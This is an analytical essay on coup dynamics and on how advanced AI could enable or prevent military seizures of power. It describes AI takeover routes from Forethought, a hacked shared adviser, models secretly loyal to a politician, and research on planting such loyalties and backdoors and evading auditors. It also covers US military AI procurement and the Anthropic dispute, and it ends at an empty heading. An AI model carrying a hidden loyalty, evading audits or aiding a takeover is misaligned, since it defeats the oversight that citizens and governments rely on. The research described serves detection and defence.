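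The August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union failed even though its leaders held high rank. The committee leading the coup failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, who had been elected president of Russia, the largest republic, two months earlier. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called the coup illegal, and crowds gathered to protect the building. That evening the committee held a televised press conference at which the Soviet vice-president's hands visibly shook. The state television news then showed Yeltsin on the tank.

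In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side won by misinformation. It convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men without support, and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. A few units did change sides, but the plotters still had far more force. Yeltsin defeated the coup with the same method that Singh recommends to plotters.

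The committee planned to storm the parliament building in the early hours of 21 August. The KGB's commando unit, Alpha, was to lead the attack, but its officers were unwilling. They expected to kill many civilians and feared that politicians would blame them afterwards. General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, stayed in contact with Yeltsin while still taking orders from the defence minister. The head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, urged the minister to withdraw. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and cancelled the attack at the last moment. Later that day the defence minister pulled the army out of Moscow, and Gorbachev returned the next day.

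It is hard to know how many officers refused on principle, because after the coup collapsed everyone had reason to say they had opposed it all along. Grachev's behaviour looks more like waiting to see who would win.

### What makes a claim of victory believable

Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it doesn't explain where officers' expectations come from. He notes that Singh's cases start in 1950, which excludes the European and Japanese coups of earlier decades, and that seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth come from Ghana.

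In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb and take over the state. They told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, and for a few hours many officers were inclined to believe it. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler was alive. Both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would never move against Hitler while he was alive, so nobody believed the plotters' claims after that.

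In February 1936, junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered several leading politicians. Some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if the generals didn't act. The rebels regarded his authority as divine, and their support collapsed.

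Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows, and Spain's king is another example of this. In the worked example, reverence for an emperor raises the threshold for joining a revolt he opposes and lowers everyone's estimate of its chances. The coordination game still describes how officers decide, but it takes their loyalties as given.

Technology has also made it harder to control what officers hear. During the Turkish coup attempt of July 2016, soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and announced they had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replied by video call from an aide's iPhone, every major opposition party condemned the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach thinks plotters now need allies in the media before they start, and have to assume that their opponents will still be able to reach the public.

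### Holding power after the first night

A coup can still fail after the plotters take the capital. The first days are often uncertain, and foreign governments' reactions can affect the result, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. During that time the plotters need the cooperation of people who are not soldiers.

Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 shows that a coup can succeed militarily and still fail if officials and workers refuse to cooperate. A naval brigade marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor. The regular army would not fight the brigade, so the elected government fled. But senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off the trains, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days.

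Colonel Alberto Natusch Busch seized power in Bolivia in November 1979. The unions went on strike, Congress would not accept him as president, and the United States suspended aid. His soldiers killed many protesters, but he resigned after sixteen days. His coup counts as a success whether researchers require seven days in power or ten, although he never really governed the country.

Foreign governments can withhold recognition, loans and trade, but this pressure usually works slowly. Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991 and held on through three years of near-total diplomatic isolation and an embargo. It gave up power only when American troops were about to invade. After the 2023 coup in Niger, neighbouring states closed their borders, Nigeria cut off electricity, and the regional central bank froze the government's assets. The junta had supporters in the streets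 and officials who kept working, and most of the sanctions ended within seven months.

A junta can survive without the approval of most citizens as long as they go to work, pay their taxes and follow instructions. Whether they do so is partly another coordination problem. A clerk who strikes alone will probably lose his job, but a junta cannot dismiss every clerk and still run the country. In Berlin the elected government and the unions called the strike openly, so each worker could expect the others to join.

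## What would AI change for officers planning a coup?

Officers planning a coup could use AI to replace some of the people plotters have always needed, and to mislead others. AI could also help a government catch them.

In an April 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the danger of an AI-enabled coup is serious even in established democracies. They are writing about AI much more capable than today's, which would outperform the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five to ten years.

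### Loyalty and access

The argument rests on three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, which means that an AI system is openly designed to obey one person or a small group. For example, an army might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first when they conflict. The robots may then carry out an illegal order.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal, as a spy does. It could spread, because AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation, and a compromised system could pass its loyalty on. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, such attacks become potentially catastrophic when AI matches human experts in AI research.

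Exclusive access gives a few people AI capabilities that everyone else lacks. They could use these capabilities to plan, to hack, or to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system so well that auditors with weaker models would never find it.

### Which routes suit an officer?

The simplest of the four ways Forethought describes to seize power with military AI is to exploit a flawed command structure. If most of an army's robots answer to one person, that person can order them to take over the government. A head of state has the best claim to that role, since he is often the formal commander-in-chief. But an officer has to run automated units from day to day, and a chief of staff could argue in a crisis that waiting for a second approval takes too long. His position would still be weaker than a president's. If the robots obey whoever is chief of staff, a president who hears of the plot can stop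 it by dismissing him.

Officers are badly placed to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, because AI companies do the training and armies mostly receive finished models. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* presents company leaders and states with covert access to the companies as the main concern. An officer would need either an accomplice at the supplier or one of the few military jobs that involve retraining models.

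Hacking the army's own machines suits a small group of officers much better. Military hackers have legitimate reasons to use the strongest tools and to study their own side's networks. They would still need a large advantage over the defenders. Forethought thinks this could happen if one company's AI designed most of the army's systems, because those systems might share the same flaws. Exclusive access has already occurred in a limited form, though under a company's control rather than an army's. In 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, to its own staff and selected outside organisations.

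The last route is to build a new force quickly and in secret. AI would design the weapons, and robots would make them, so there would be no workers to raise the alarm. Forethought's example is a company executive who already owns the factories, but it adds that a senior officer could abuse procurement to build a personal guard. Secret military budgets would help him hide this. But factories that can make an army without human workers don't exist, and if they did, the officer would probably have to get them from an executive like the one in Forethought's example.

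A serving general's best chance of seizing power is therefore through the command structure, and a cyber commander's is through hacking. Officers would mostly depend on civilians for secret loyalties and secret factories.

### Fewer commanders to persuade

AI would also change the coordination game that commanders play during a coup. Suppose an army has ten units and a coup needs a majority, or six. A plotter who commands one ordinary unit has to win over five of the other nine. If four of the ten units are automated and obey him, he needs only two of the remaining six.

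To see how much this matters, suppose each of the other commanders has a 30% chance of joining, whatever the rest do. The chance that at least two of six join is 1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 58%. The same method gives the other figures here:

| Situation | Commanders he must win over | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No automated units, and he commands one ordinary unit | 5 of 9 | 10% |
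| Four automated units obey him | 2 of 6 | 58% |
| Someone switches those four units off | 4 of 6 | 7% |
| Four automated units obey the government, and he commands one ordinary unit | 5 of 5 | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented. Real commanders also copy one another, which probably makes the effect stronger in both directions. If four units were certain to march for the coup or to defend the government, wavering commanders would expect that side to win.

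Soldiers may also wait to see which side is winning before they act, but robots would not. In Moscow in 1991, the KGB's commandos were unwilling to attack the parliament, and the plotters gave up. Robots that obeyed the plotters would have attacked, but if they had obeyed Gorbachev instead, they would have disregarded the plotters' announcement that he was ill.

A plotter might need far fewer than four units in ten. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says that secretly loyal systems making up 10% of a force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Luttwak reasons the same way about battalions that stay in barracks. A seemingly safe design, in which robots stop when they can't tell who is lawfully in charge, would therefore leave an army of such robots unable to resist anyone who controlled a few that kept going.

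### A shared adviser that announces the coup

One of Forethought's scenarios describes a coup carried out without robots. An army relies on AI for strategic advice, and although it has several suppliers, most personnel use the same system because it is better than the others. As tension with a foreign rival grows, some senior officers, including the few people cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, become convinced that the civilian government will fatally compromise national security. They hack the advice system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already happened. They then occupy the main government buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the army seriously resists.

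The hacked adviser serves the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station and has the advantage that officers are used to trusting it. But its advice appears on private screens, so unlike a broadcast, it can coordinate officers only if they realise that their colleagues are reading the same thing.

Officers with doubts could also telephone each other, as the Spanish commanders did in 1981. The German plotters of July 1944 told their colleagues that Hitler was dead, and their support collapsed once it became clear he was alive. A hacked AI adviser might give the plotters a few hours, which can be enough, but it couldn't stop the president from appearing on television.

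The scenario also assumes that officers would trust an AI system's answer about whom to obey. Many American military personnel already use AI models for back-office work, but that is very different from relying on a model to determine who runs the country.

### Secret loyalties in the laboratory

Researchers have begun to test whether a secret loyalty can be built into a model and whether auditors would find it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely downloadable Chinese model, to favour one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In test conversations meant to trigger the loyalty, all three models showed it about 70% of the time, compared with at most 1% when the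 conversation was about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with "black-box" methods, which question a model without looking inside it. Auditors who knew only that there might be a secret loyalty never found it with any of five standard techniques, in 30 attempts per technique on each model. They still failed when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew which politician it served, the best technique worked 17% of the time.

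Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random examples from a set in which one in eight was planted, and five of the seven it rated most worrying were planted. When about one in thirty was planted, one of the three it rated most worrying was planted. These samples are tiny, but finding even one planted example gives an auditor a reason to look for more.

Auditors did better in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses per run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best tool. Success also depended heavily on how the model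 had been trained, and averaged only 22% on the hardest type.

In *AuditBench*, tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best questioning tools, but other researchers have had more success using a model's internal activity. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). These prompts almost certainly don't include the secret trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models many new prompts and look for those on which their internal activity differs most.

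They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for each suspect model and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most revealing prompts came first. For one model with a planted trigger, the method scored 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. For a "sleeper agent" that turns hostile when it sees a certain marker, it scored 0.40, against 0.17. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to evade the method, but it could do so only by weakening its hidden behaviour.

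Other detectors are easier to evade. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that every method it tested scored above 0.94 at detecting a simple trigger, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The established methods did worse on a model trained to hide its trigger from them.

All these loyalties and triggers are far simpler than a plotter would want. Lamerton and Roger's models reacted to one kind of conversation and did not plan or look for opportunities. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, conclude that simple backdoors are already feasible, and cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one. They judge that models still lack the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone across many settings, but might gain them soon. Haselhorst and colleagues' approach might miss such a broad loyalty because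 it depends on the hidden behaviour being rare. A clean model that imitated the suspect model's everyday work could learn the loyalty too.

An AI model can also develop something like a loyalty by accident. In July 2025, people found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended.

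Defenders have one advantage, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out, because a secret loyalty has to serve somebody in particular and auditors can test for loyalty to each suspect by name. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and company leaders, or between 500 and 2,000 including the companies' technical insiders. Such a list might well include a chief of staff but would probably miss a colonel, although colonels and lower ranks led nearly half of the coup attempts in De Bruin's data.

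### What officers could do with the tools of late 2026

Most of the military routes to power require robots that can replace soldiers, which don't exist yet. Today's attack drones can kill a leader, but that doesn't give the killers control of the state.

AI that could replace people who refuse to cooperate after a coup is even further off. Davidson tells AXRP about a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because discontent had become so widespread, and he suggests that a junta with powerful enough AI could replace the people it depended on. The strikers who defeated the Kapp Putsch ran the trains, gas and electricity, and a language model can't do those jobs.

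Current models could make more difference before a coup than during one, because they can do staff work that a plotter would otherwise have to share with colleagues, any of whom might report the plot. On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish officer told the intelligence service about the coup planned for that night, and the plotters had to start hours early, while people were still awake and watching television.

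Suppose each person in a plot has a 2% chance of giving it away. A plot with 100 members then has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of staying secret. If AI lets the plotters manage with 30 people, that chance rises to 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Reducing the number of people needed may be the most realistic help that today's AI could give. This applies only to planning, since the plotters still need troops to carry out the coup, and it assumes that the model complies with their requests.

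AI could also affect how often officers want to attempt a coup. Forethought expects it to cause upheaval through job losses and sharper rivalry between states, which could give officers a motive or a pretext. But AI could make coups rarer if it makes poor countries grow faster, because slow economic growth is one of the few causes of coups that held up in Gassebner and colleagues' tests.

### How AI could expose or stop a plot

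Governments can use AI too, and they own the army's networks and can monitor their officers openly. Rulers have long spied on their armies, but they needed trustworthy people to read the reports. AI can read far more messages and travel records than any staff of analysts. If this raised each plotter's chance of exposure from 2% to 6%, the 30-member plot would have about a 16% chance (0.94³⁰) of staying secret. That would cancel nearly all the benefit of using AI to keep the plot small.

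Surveillance on this scale would also produce many false alarms, because very few officers are plotting at any time. If an army has 10,000 officers and ten are plotting, a system that catches nine of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would produce about 109 names, 100 of them innocent. A frightened ruler might dismiss them all. That could provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, since officers who expect to lose their posts, as Idi Amin did in 1971, have less reason to wait. The service that runs the surveillance would also know a great deal about everyone else, including the ruler.

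Plotters who use AI also leave records, as those who use messaging apps do. After Turkey's failed coup, investigators recovered the plotters' orders from a WhatsApp group. Someone who wants an AI system to do something illicit usually has to explain it in ordinary language, so *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends monitoring what people ask of AI systems. Forethought proposes that AI developers log use and review it later, and that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Logs and alerts won't help if they go only to people in the plot, such as a chief of staff who is leading it.

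Loyal forces may have equally good AI, which they could use to repair hacked systems, check the plotters' claims and reach other commanders quickly. The shared-adviser scenario becomes much less convincing if officers can put the same question to a second company's model. For similar reasons, Forethought wants armies to buy from several suppliers. A secret loyalty planted at one company probably won't be present in another's models, so each company's models can be used to check the other's. This protection disappears if one company gets far ahead, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers such a lead more likely than not.

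Machines can also run out of power, break down or lose contact with their operators, and the technicians who maintain them can refuse to work. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. In the ten-unit example, switching off the plotter's four automated units cuts his chance of success from 58% to 7%. But the switch would be worth capturing, because a plotter who held it could shut down the government's machines.

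### What the balance depends on

In the ten-unit example, the plotter's chance of success depends heavily on whom the machines obey. The same four units raise it from 10% to 58% if they follow him and reduce it almost to nothing if they defend the government. Forethought suggests spreading control so that a general can command large numbers of machines only through human subordinates or with several people's approval. People could then refuse to take part in a coup, as they can now. These safeguards would also make an army slower, and Forethought fears that governments would skip them in a war or an arms race.

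The other main assumption is that access to AI is unequal. Officers with much better AI than everyone else could hack the army's systems or take over its advisers before anyone understood what was happening. If the government and the rest of the army have similar tools, it is much less clear that AI helps the plotters at all. With current models, that depends mainly on whether AI reduces the number of plotters needed faster than it increases each one's chance of being caught, and nobody has measured either effect.

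AI's effect will also differ between countries. Coups cluster in poor states, whose armies will probably be among the last to replace soldiers with robots. For some time, AI will matter there mainly for planning and surveillance. The armies likely to automate first belong to rich or powerful countries, most of which have had no successful coup since 1950. Davidson says on AXRP that soldiers in the democracies among them are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Each robot that replaces a soldier weakens that protection a little, unless its designers build in a substitute.

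## How much frontier AI do armed forces and intelligence agencies buy?

Armies buy frontier AI from companies rather than train it themselves, so an officer's chance of using it to take power depends partly on what those purchases give the army. The United States is the best-documented buyer. Its armed forces went from small trials in 2024 to running commercial models on classified networks in 2026, though their publicly known spending remains tiny compared with what the suppliers earn from other customers.

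### How the companies came to sell to the military

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models in January 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Both companies now compete for defence work (The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

Google had made its promise in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used image recognition to analyse military video. The company let its Maven contract lapse. The protests changed what Google would sell for several years, but the military could still buy the same services from other companies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), Palantir, Amazon and others carried on the work, and Maven is now a permanent programme with long-term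 funding.

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that told US defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also barred some uses, such as tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Fortune (2024) reported that much of the military's work with generative AI at that point still consisted of small projects and tests.

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reports that the companies were to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. The department did not say which missions the systems were for.

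More details of the contracts became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them and received over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had promised prototypes for warfighting, intelligence and logistics. They also agreed to brief officials on what future models will probably be able to do, take part in simulated crises with them and comment on the department's plans for AI. In return, the department may brief the companies on military operations and threats. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI place engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world.

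Most personnel use these models through the GenAI.mil portal, which at first offered only Google's Gemini. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It had already signed agreements in May 2026 with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

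### What users can and cannot do

GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information. Its version of ChatGPT lets people chat, upload files and set up simple assistants for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. The department intends it for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

One official complained that the portal offers no way to connect the models to other software, build agents or have the AI work inside an inbox. The official pays for Claude, Anthropic's model, at home and can do there in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The restrictions may be loosening, since the GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July 2026.

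Commanders use the classified systems for more serious work. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google left, now includes language models. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran in 2026, including for "target identification". Anthropic's policy for military customers also allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

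A general plotting to seize power would not get exclusive access to AI through GenAI.mil, because his rivals have the same chatbot. Fewer people can use the classified systems, and an officer who kept his colleagues off them during a crisis would have a real advantage.

### The Anthropic dispute

Claude was the model the military relied on for classified work when the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's terms, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

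In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept an any-lawful-use clause instead, which lets a government use an AI model for any lawful purpose without further limits from the supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract the department signed. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

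The department held that officials answerable to the president should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law. Hegseth did not want any supplier to have a veto. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department telephoned to ask, which would be awkward in a war.

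On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here".

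The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had secret access to deployed models. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

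On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which dates from 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI.

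The judges disagreed about what the 2018 law means by a supplier that might "manipulate" a system or "deny" its operation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave these words their plain meaning, regardless of the supplier's motive. Under that reading, a company that limits what its product will do can be a risk even if it means no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

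On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Michael had said on 10 September that the department had already moved about 90% of the classified work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month.

Some of those suppliers also set limits. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. According to The Commercial Dispatch, one company's agreement includes language about human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously. These terms look much like what Anthropic wanted, but outsiders can't compare them properly because the department redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract. The released papers included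 a draft request to minimise the model's refusals, which both sides say is not in the final version.

### What the quarrel means for coups

The uses Anthropic excluded, watching the population and killing without soldiers, are the ones that would help plotters most. But the company could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy, and a contract would be unlikely to deter someone ready to overthrow the government. Such limits could be more useful earlier, by discouraging an army from building these systems and practising with them in peacetime.

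The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's position, arguing that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a danger in war even if it doesn't intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. This is a reasonable point about civilian control, because suppliers aren't elected. It is less reassuring if the threat is a self-coup, in which the president's own appointees may be the danger.

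The demand that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models came from the president and his appointees. Generals did not lead it, and a group of retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The dispute shows civilian leaders removing limits on what they can order the military to do, so it is poor evidence that the American military is gathering AI for its own political purposes.

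Trump went further on 5 June 2026 by replacing Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. It orders faster adoption and requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify AI that American troops depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Agencies must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties.

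The rule against disabling AI makes sense for a war, but in a coup it would hinder a supplier that wanted to cut off the plotters, because the supplier would first have to work out which officials could still give lawful approval.

### Is military spending a growing share of the industry?

The military's use of frontier AI has grown, but its spending is harder to judge because the available totals cover different things. Fortune counted AI contracts in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted money set aside for nine companies that had either won recent AI awards or owned large stakes in companies that had.

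| Total | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, two years to October 2024 | about $670 million | AI contracts with nearly 323 companies |
| Agreements of July 2025 | up to $800 million | Ceilings for four frontier developers |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, last fiscal year | over $5.8 billion | All Defense Department work by nine AI firms |

Fortune's figure comes to about $335 million a year. The Bulletin's $5.8 billion is about seventeen times larger, but the gap doesn't measure growth in spending, because the Bulletin's total isn't limited to frontier AI and large technology companies also sell the department cloud storage and ordinary software. Fortune reports that contract value was up 20% on 2021 and 2022. The $5.8 billion is only about 0.6% of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion.

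A contract's ceiling doesn't show how much the department has spent. When the department announced OpenAI's $200 million award, it committed just under $2 million, or about 1% of the maximum. Later payments may have been much larger.

Even if OpenAI had received the full $200 million in one year, the money would have been about 1.5% of its roughly $13 billion in revenue for 2025. The same sum would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $350 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2024.

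OpenAI's total revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, so its military revenue had to grow even faster to become a larger share of the total. It probably did for a while, since it started close to zero. Whether the share kept rising in 2026 depends on the classified agreements, and the department did not say how much it was paying each company under them, according to the Miami Herald. Some of the formal contracts had not been signed when the department announced the agreements.

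Even purchases that aren't secret are hard to count. The department often buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which skip many of the normal contracting rules and do not appear in USAspending, the public database of government contracts. In September 2025 Congress's auditors found that the department did not understand its data on these agreements well. Agencies also buy models through intermediaries, as when they use Claude inside another contractor's product, so a payment to Palantir or Amazon may include an unknown amount for an AI developer.

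Frontier AI companies do not appear to depend on the military for their income. The government's leverage over them comes more from its power to keep other customers away. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while its own military agreement was worth at most $200 million.

### Intelligence agencies

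American intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic makes a version called Claude Gov for national security customers. The agencies also invest in suppliers through In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund set up to bring new technology to the CIA. In-Q-Tel put about $2 million into Palantir when the company was new, and is still the largest funder of private defence technology firms. The government publishes its total intelligence budget but not how much of it goes to AI.

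Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos, may be the most significant acquisition, and agencies may have paid nothing for it. Anthropic gave government partners access in April 2026, weeks after Trump's ban. Judge Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, was among the agencies that began using it. Very few organisations had the model at the time, so this is among the closest known cases to an intelligence agency having exclusive access to a powerful hacking tool.

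This access was not very exclusive, however. Anthropic also gave the model to selected companies so that they could repair their software, and by early June it was preparing to release models of the same class to the public, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. At that pace, an agency would keep such a lead for months. Plotters who were ready to act might need the tool for only one night, so a lead of that length could still be enough.

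### Israel, France and China

American companies also supply foreign forces. During the wars in Gaza and Lebanon, American technology companies quietly helped Israel track targets, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence service, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could cut off the services because it ran them in its own data centres.

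Foreign governments have to worry that Washington, as well as the companies, could cut off their access to AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Mistral, a Paris company that builds models for defence, gives France a domestic alternative. The French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with it around the start of 2026 and runs the models on infrastructure that France controls. This protects France from having its access cut off from abroad, but it does little to limit what French officers do with the models. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European company that objected to a military use could rely only on its contract.

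China's army can buy from Chinese companies, and since 2025 it has issued tenders for systems built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some of its researchers have also used American models without the suppliers' agreement. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the army had adapted Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download, into a tool for gathering intelligence. In July 2026 C4ISRNet reported that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

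Downloadable models matter most in the poorer countries where coups usually happen. With some computers, a few engineers and an internet connection, an army there can have a capable model for planning and analysis without a large budget or an agreement with OpenAI. No company can later withdraw the model or keep a record of what the officers ask it.

### Possession or dependence?

A military that wanted to act alone would own enough to get through a coup, but it would depend on others afterwards.

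According to evidence from the Anthropic litigation, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the Defense Department's systems. The model doesn't change by itself, and the company can replace it only by training and delivering a new one. If American officers staged a coup with a model deployed this way, its developer couldn't switch it off. Coups usually succeed or fail within days, so it wouldn't matter that the model was slowly becoming outdated.

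The supplier probably wouldn't notice the plot either. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. The logging that Forethought proposes would therefore have to happen inside the government.

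An army can have a model without every officer controlling it. A commander normally has a user account, which an administrator can close, and cloud companies help run the data centres. A plotter would have to win over the administrators and cloud staff or capture the places where they work, much as earlier plotters had to capture the radio station. The government could try to cut off the plotters by doing the same.

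Dependence on suppliers would become a problem over the following months. The department needed about half a year to move most of its classified work away from one supplier, even with the president's support and several competitors eager to replace it. A junta might have no willing supplier. It could keep using the models it had, but they would fall behind those of foreign powers and perhaps of its domestic opponents.

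A junta could also try to force AI companies to cooperate. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that even an elected government considers this, and a junta would have fewer scruples. Soldiers could occupy a data centre fairly easily, but making researchers train a better model would be much harder, because they could work slowly, leave the country or sabotage the result in ways that officers would struggle to detect. Wolfgang Kapp had similar trouble with Germany's central bank during his 1920 putsch.

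OpenAI can now station its engineers with military commands, which could raise or lower the risk of a seizure of power. The engineers would make a commander more capable and give him experts on site. But they are also civilians whose employer is outside the chain of command, and one of them might notice something odd and report it.

### Several suppliers

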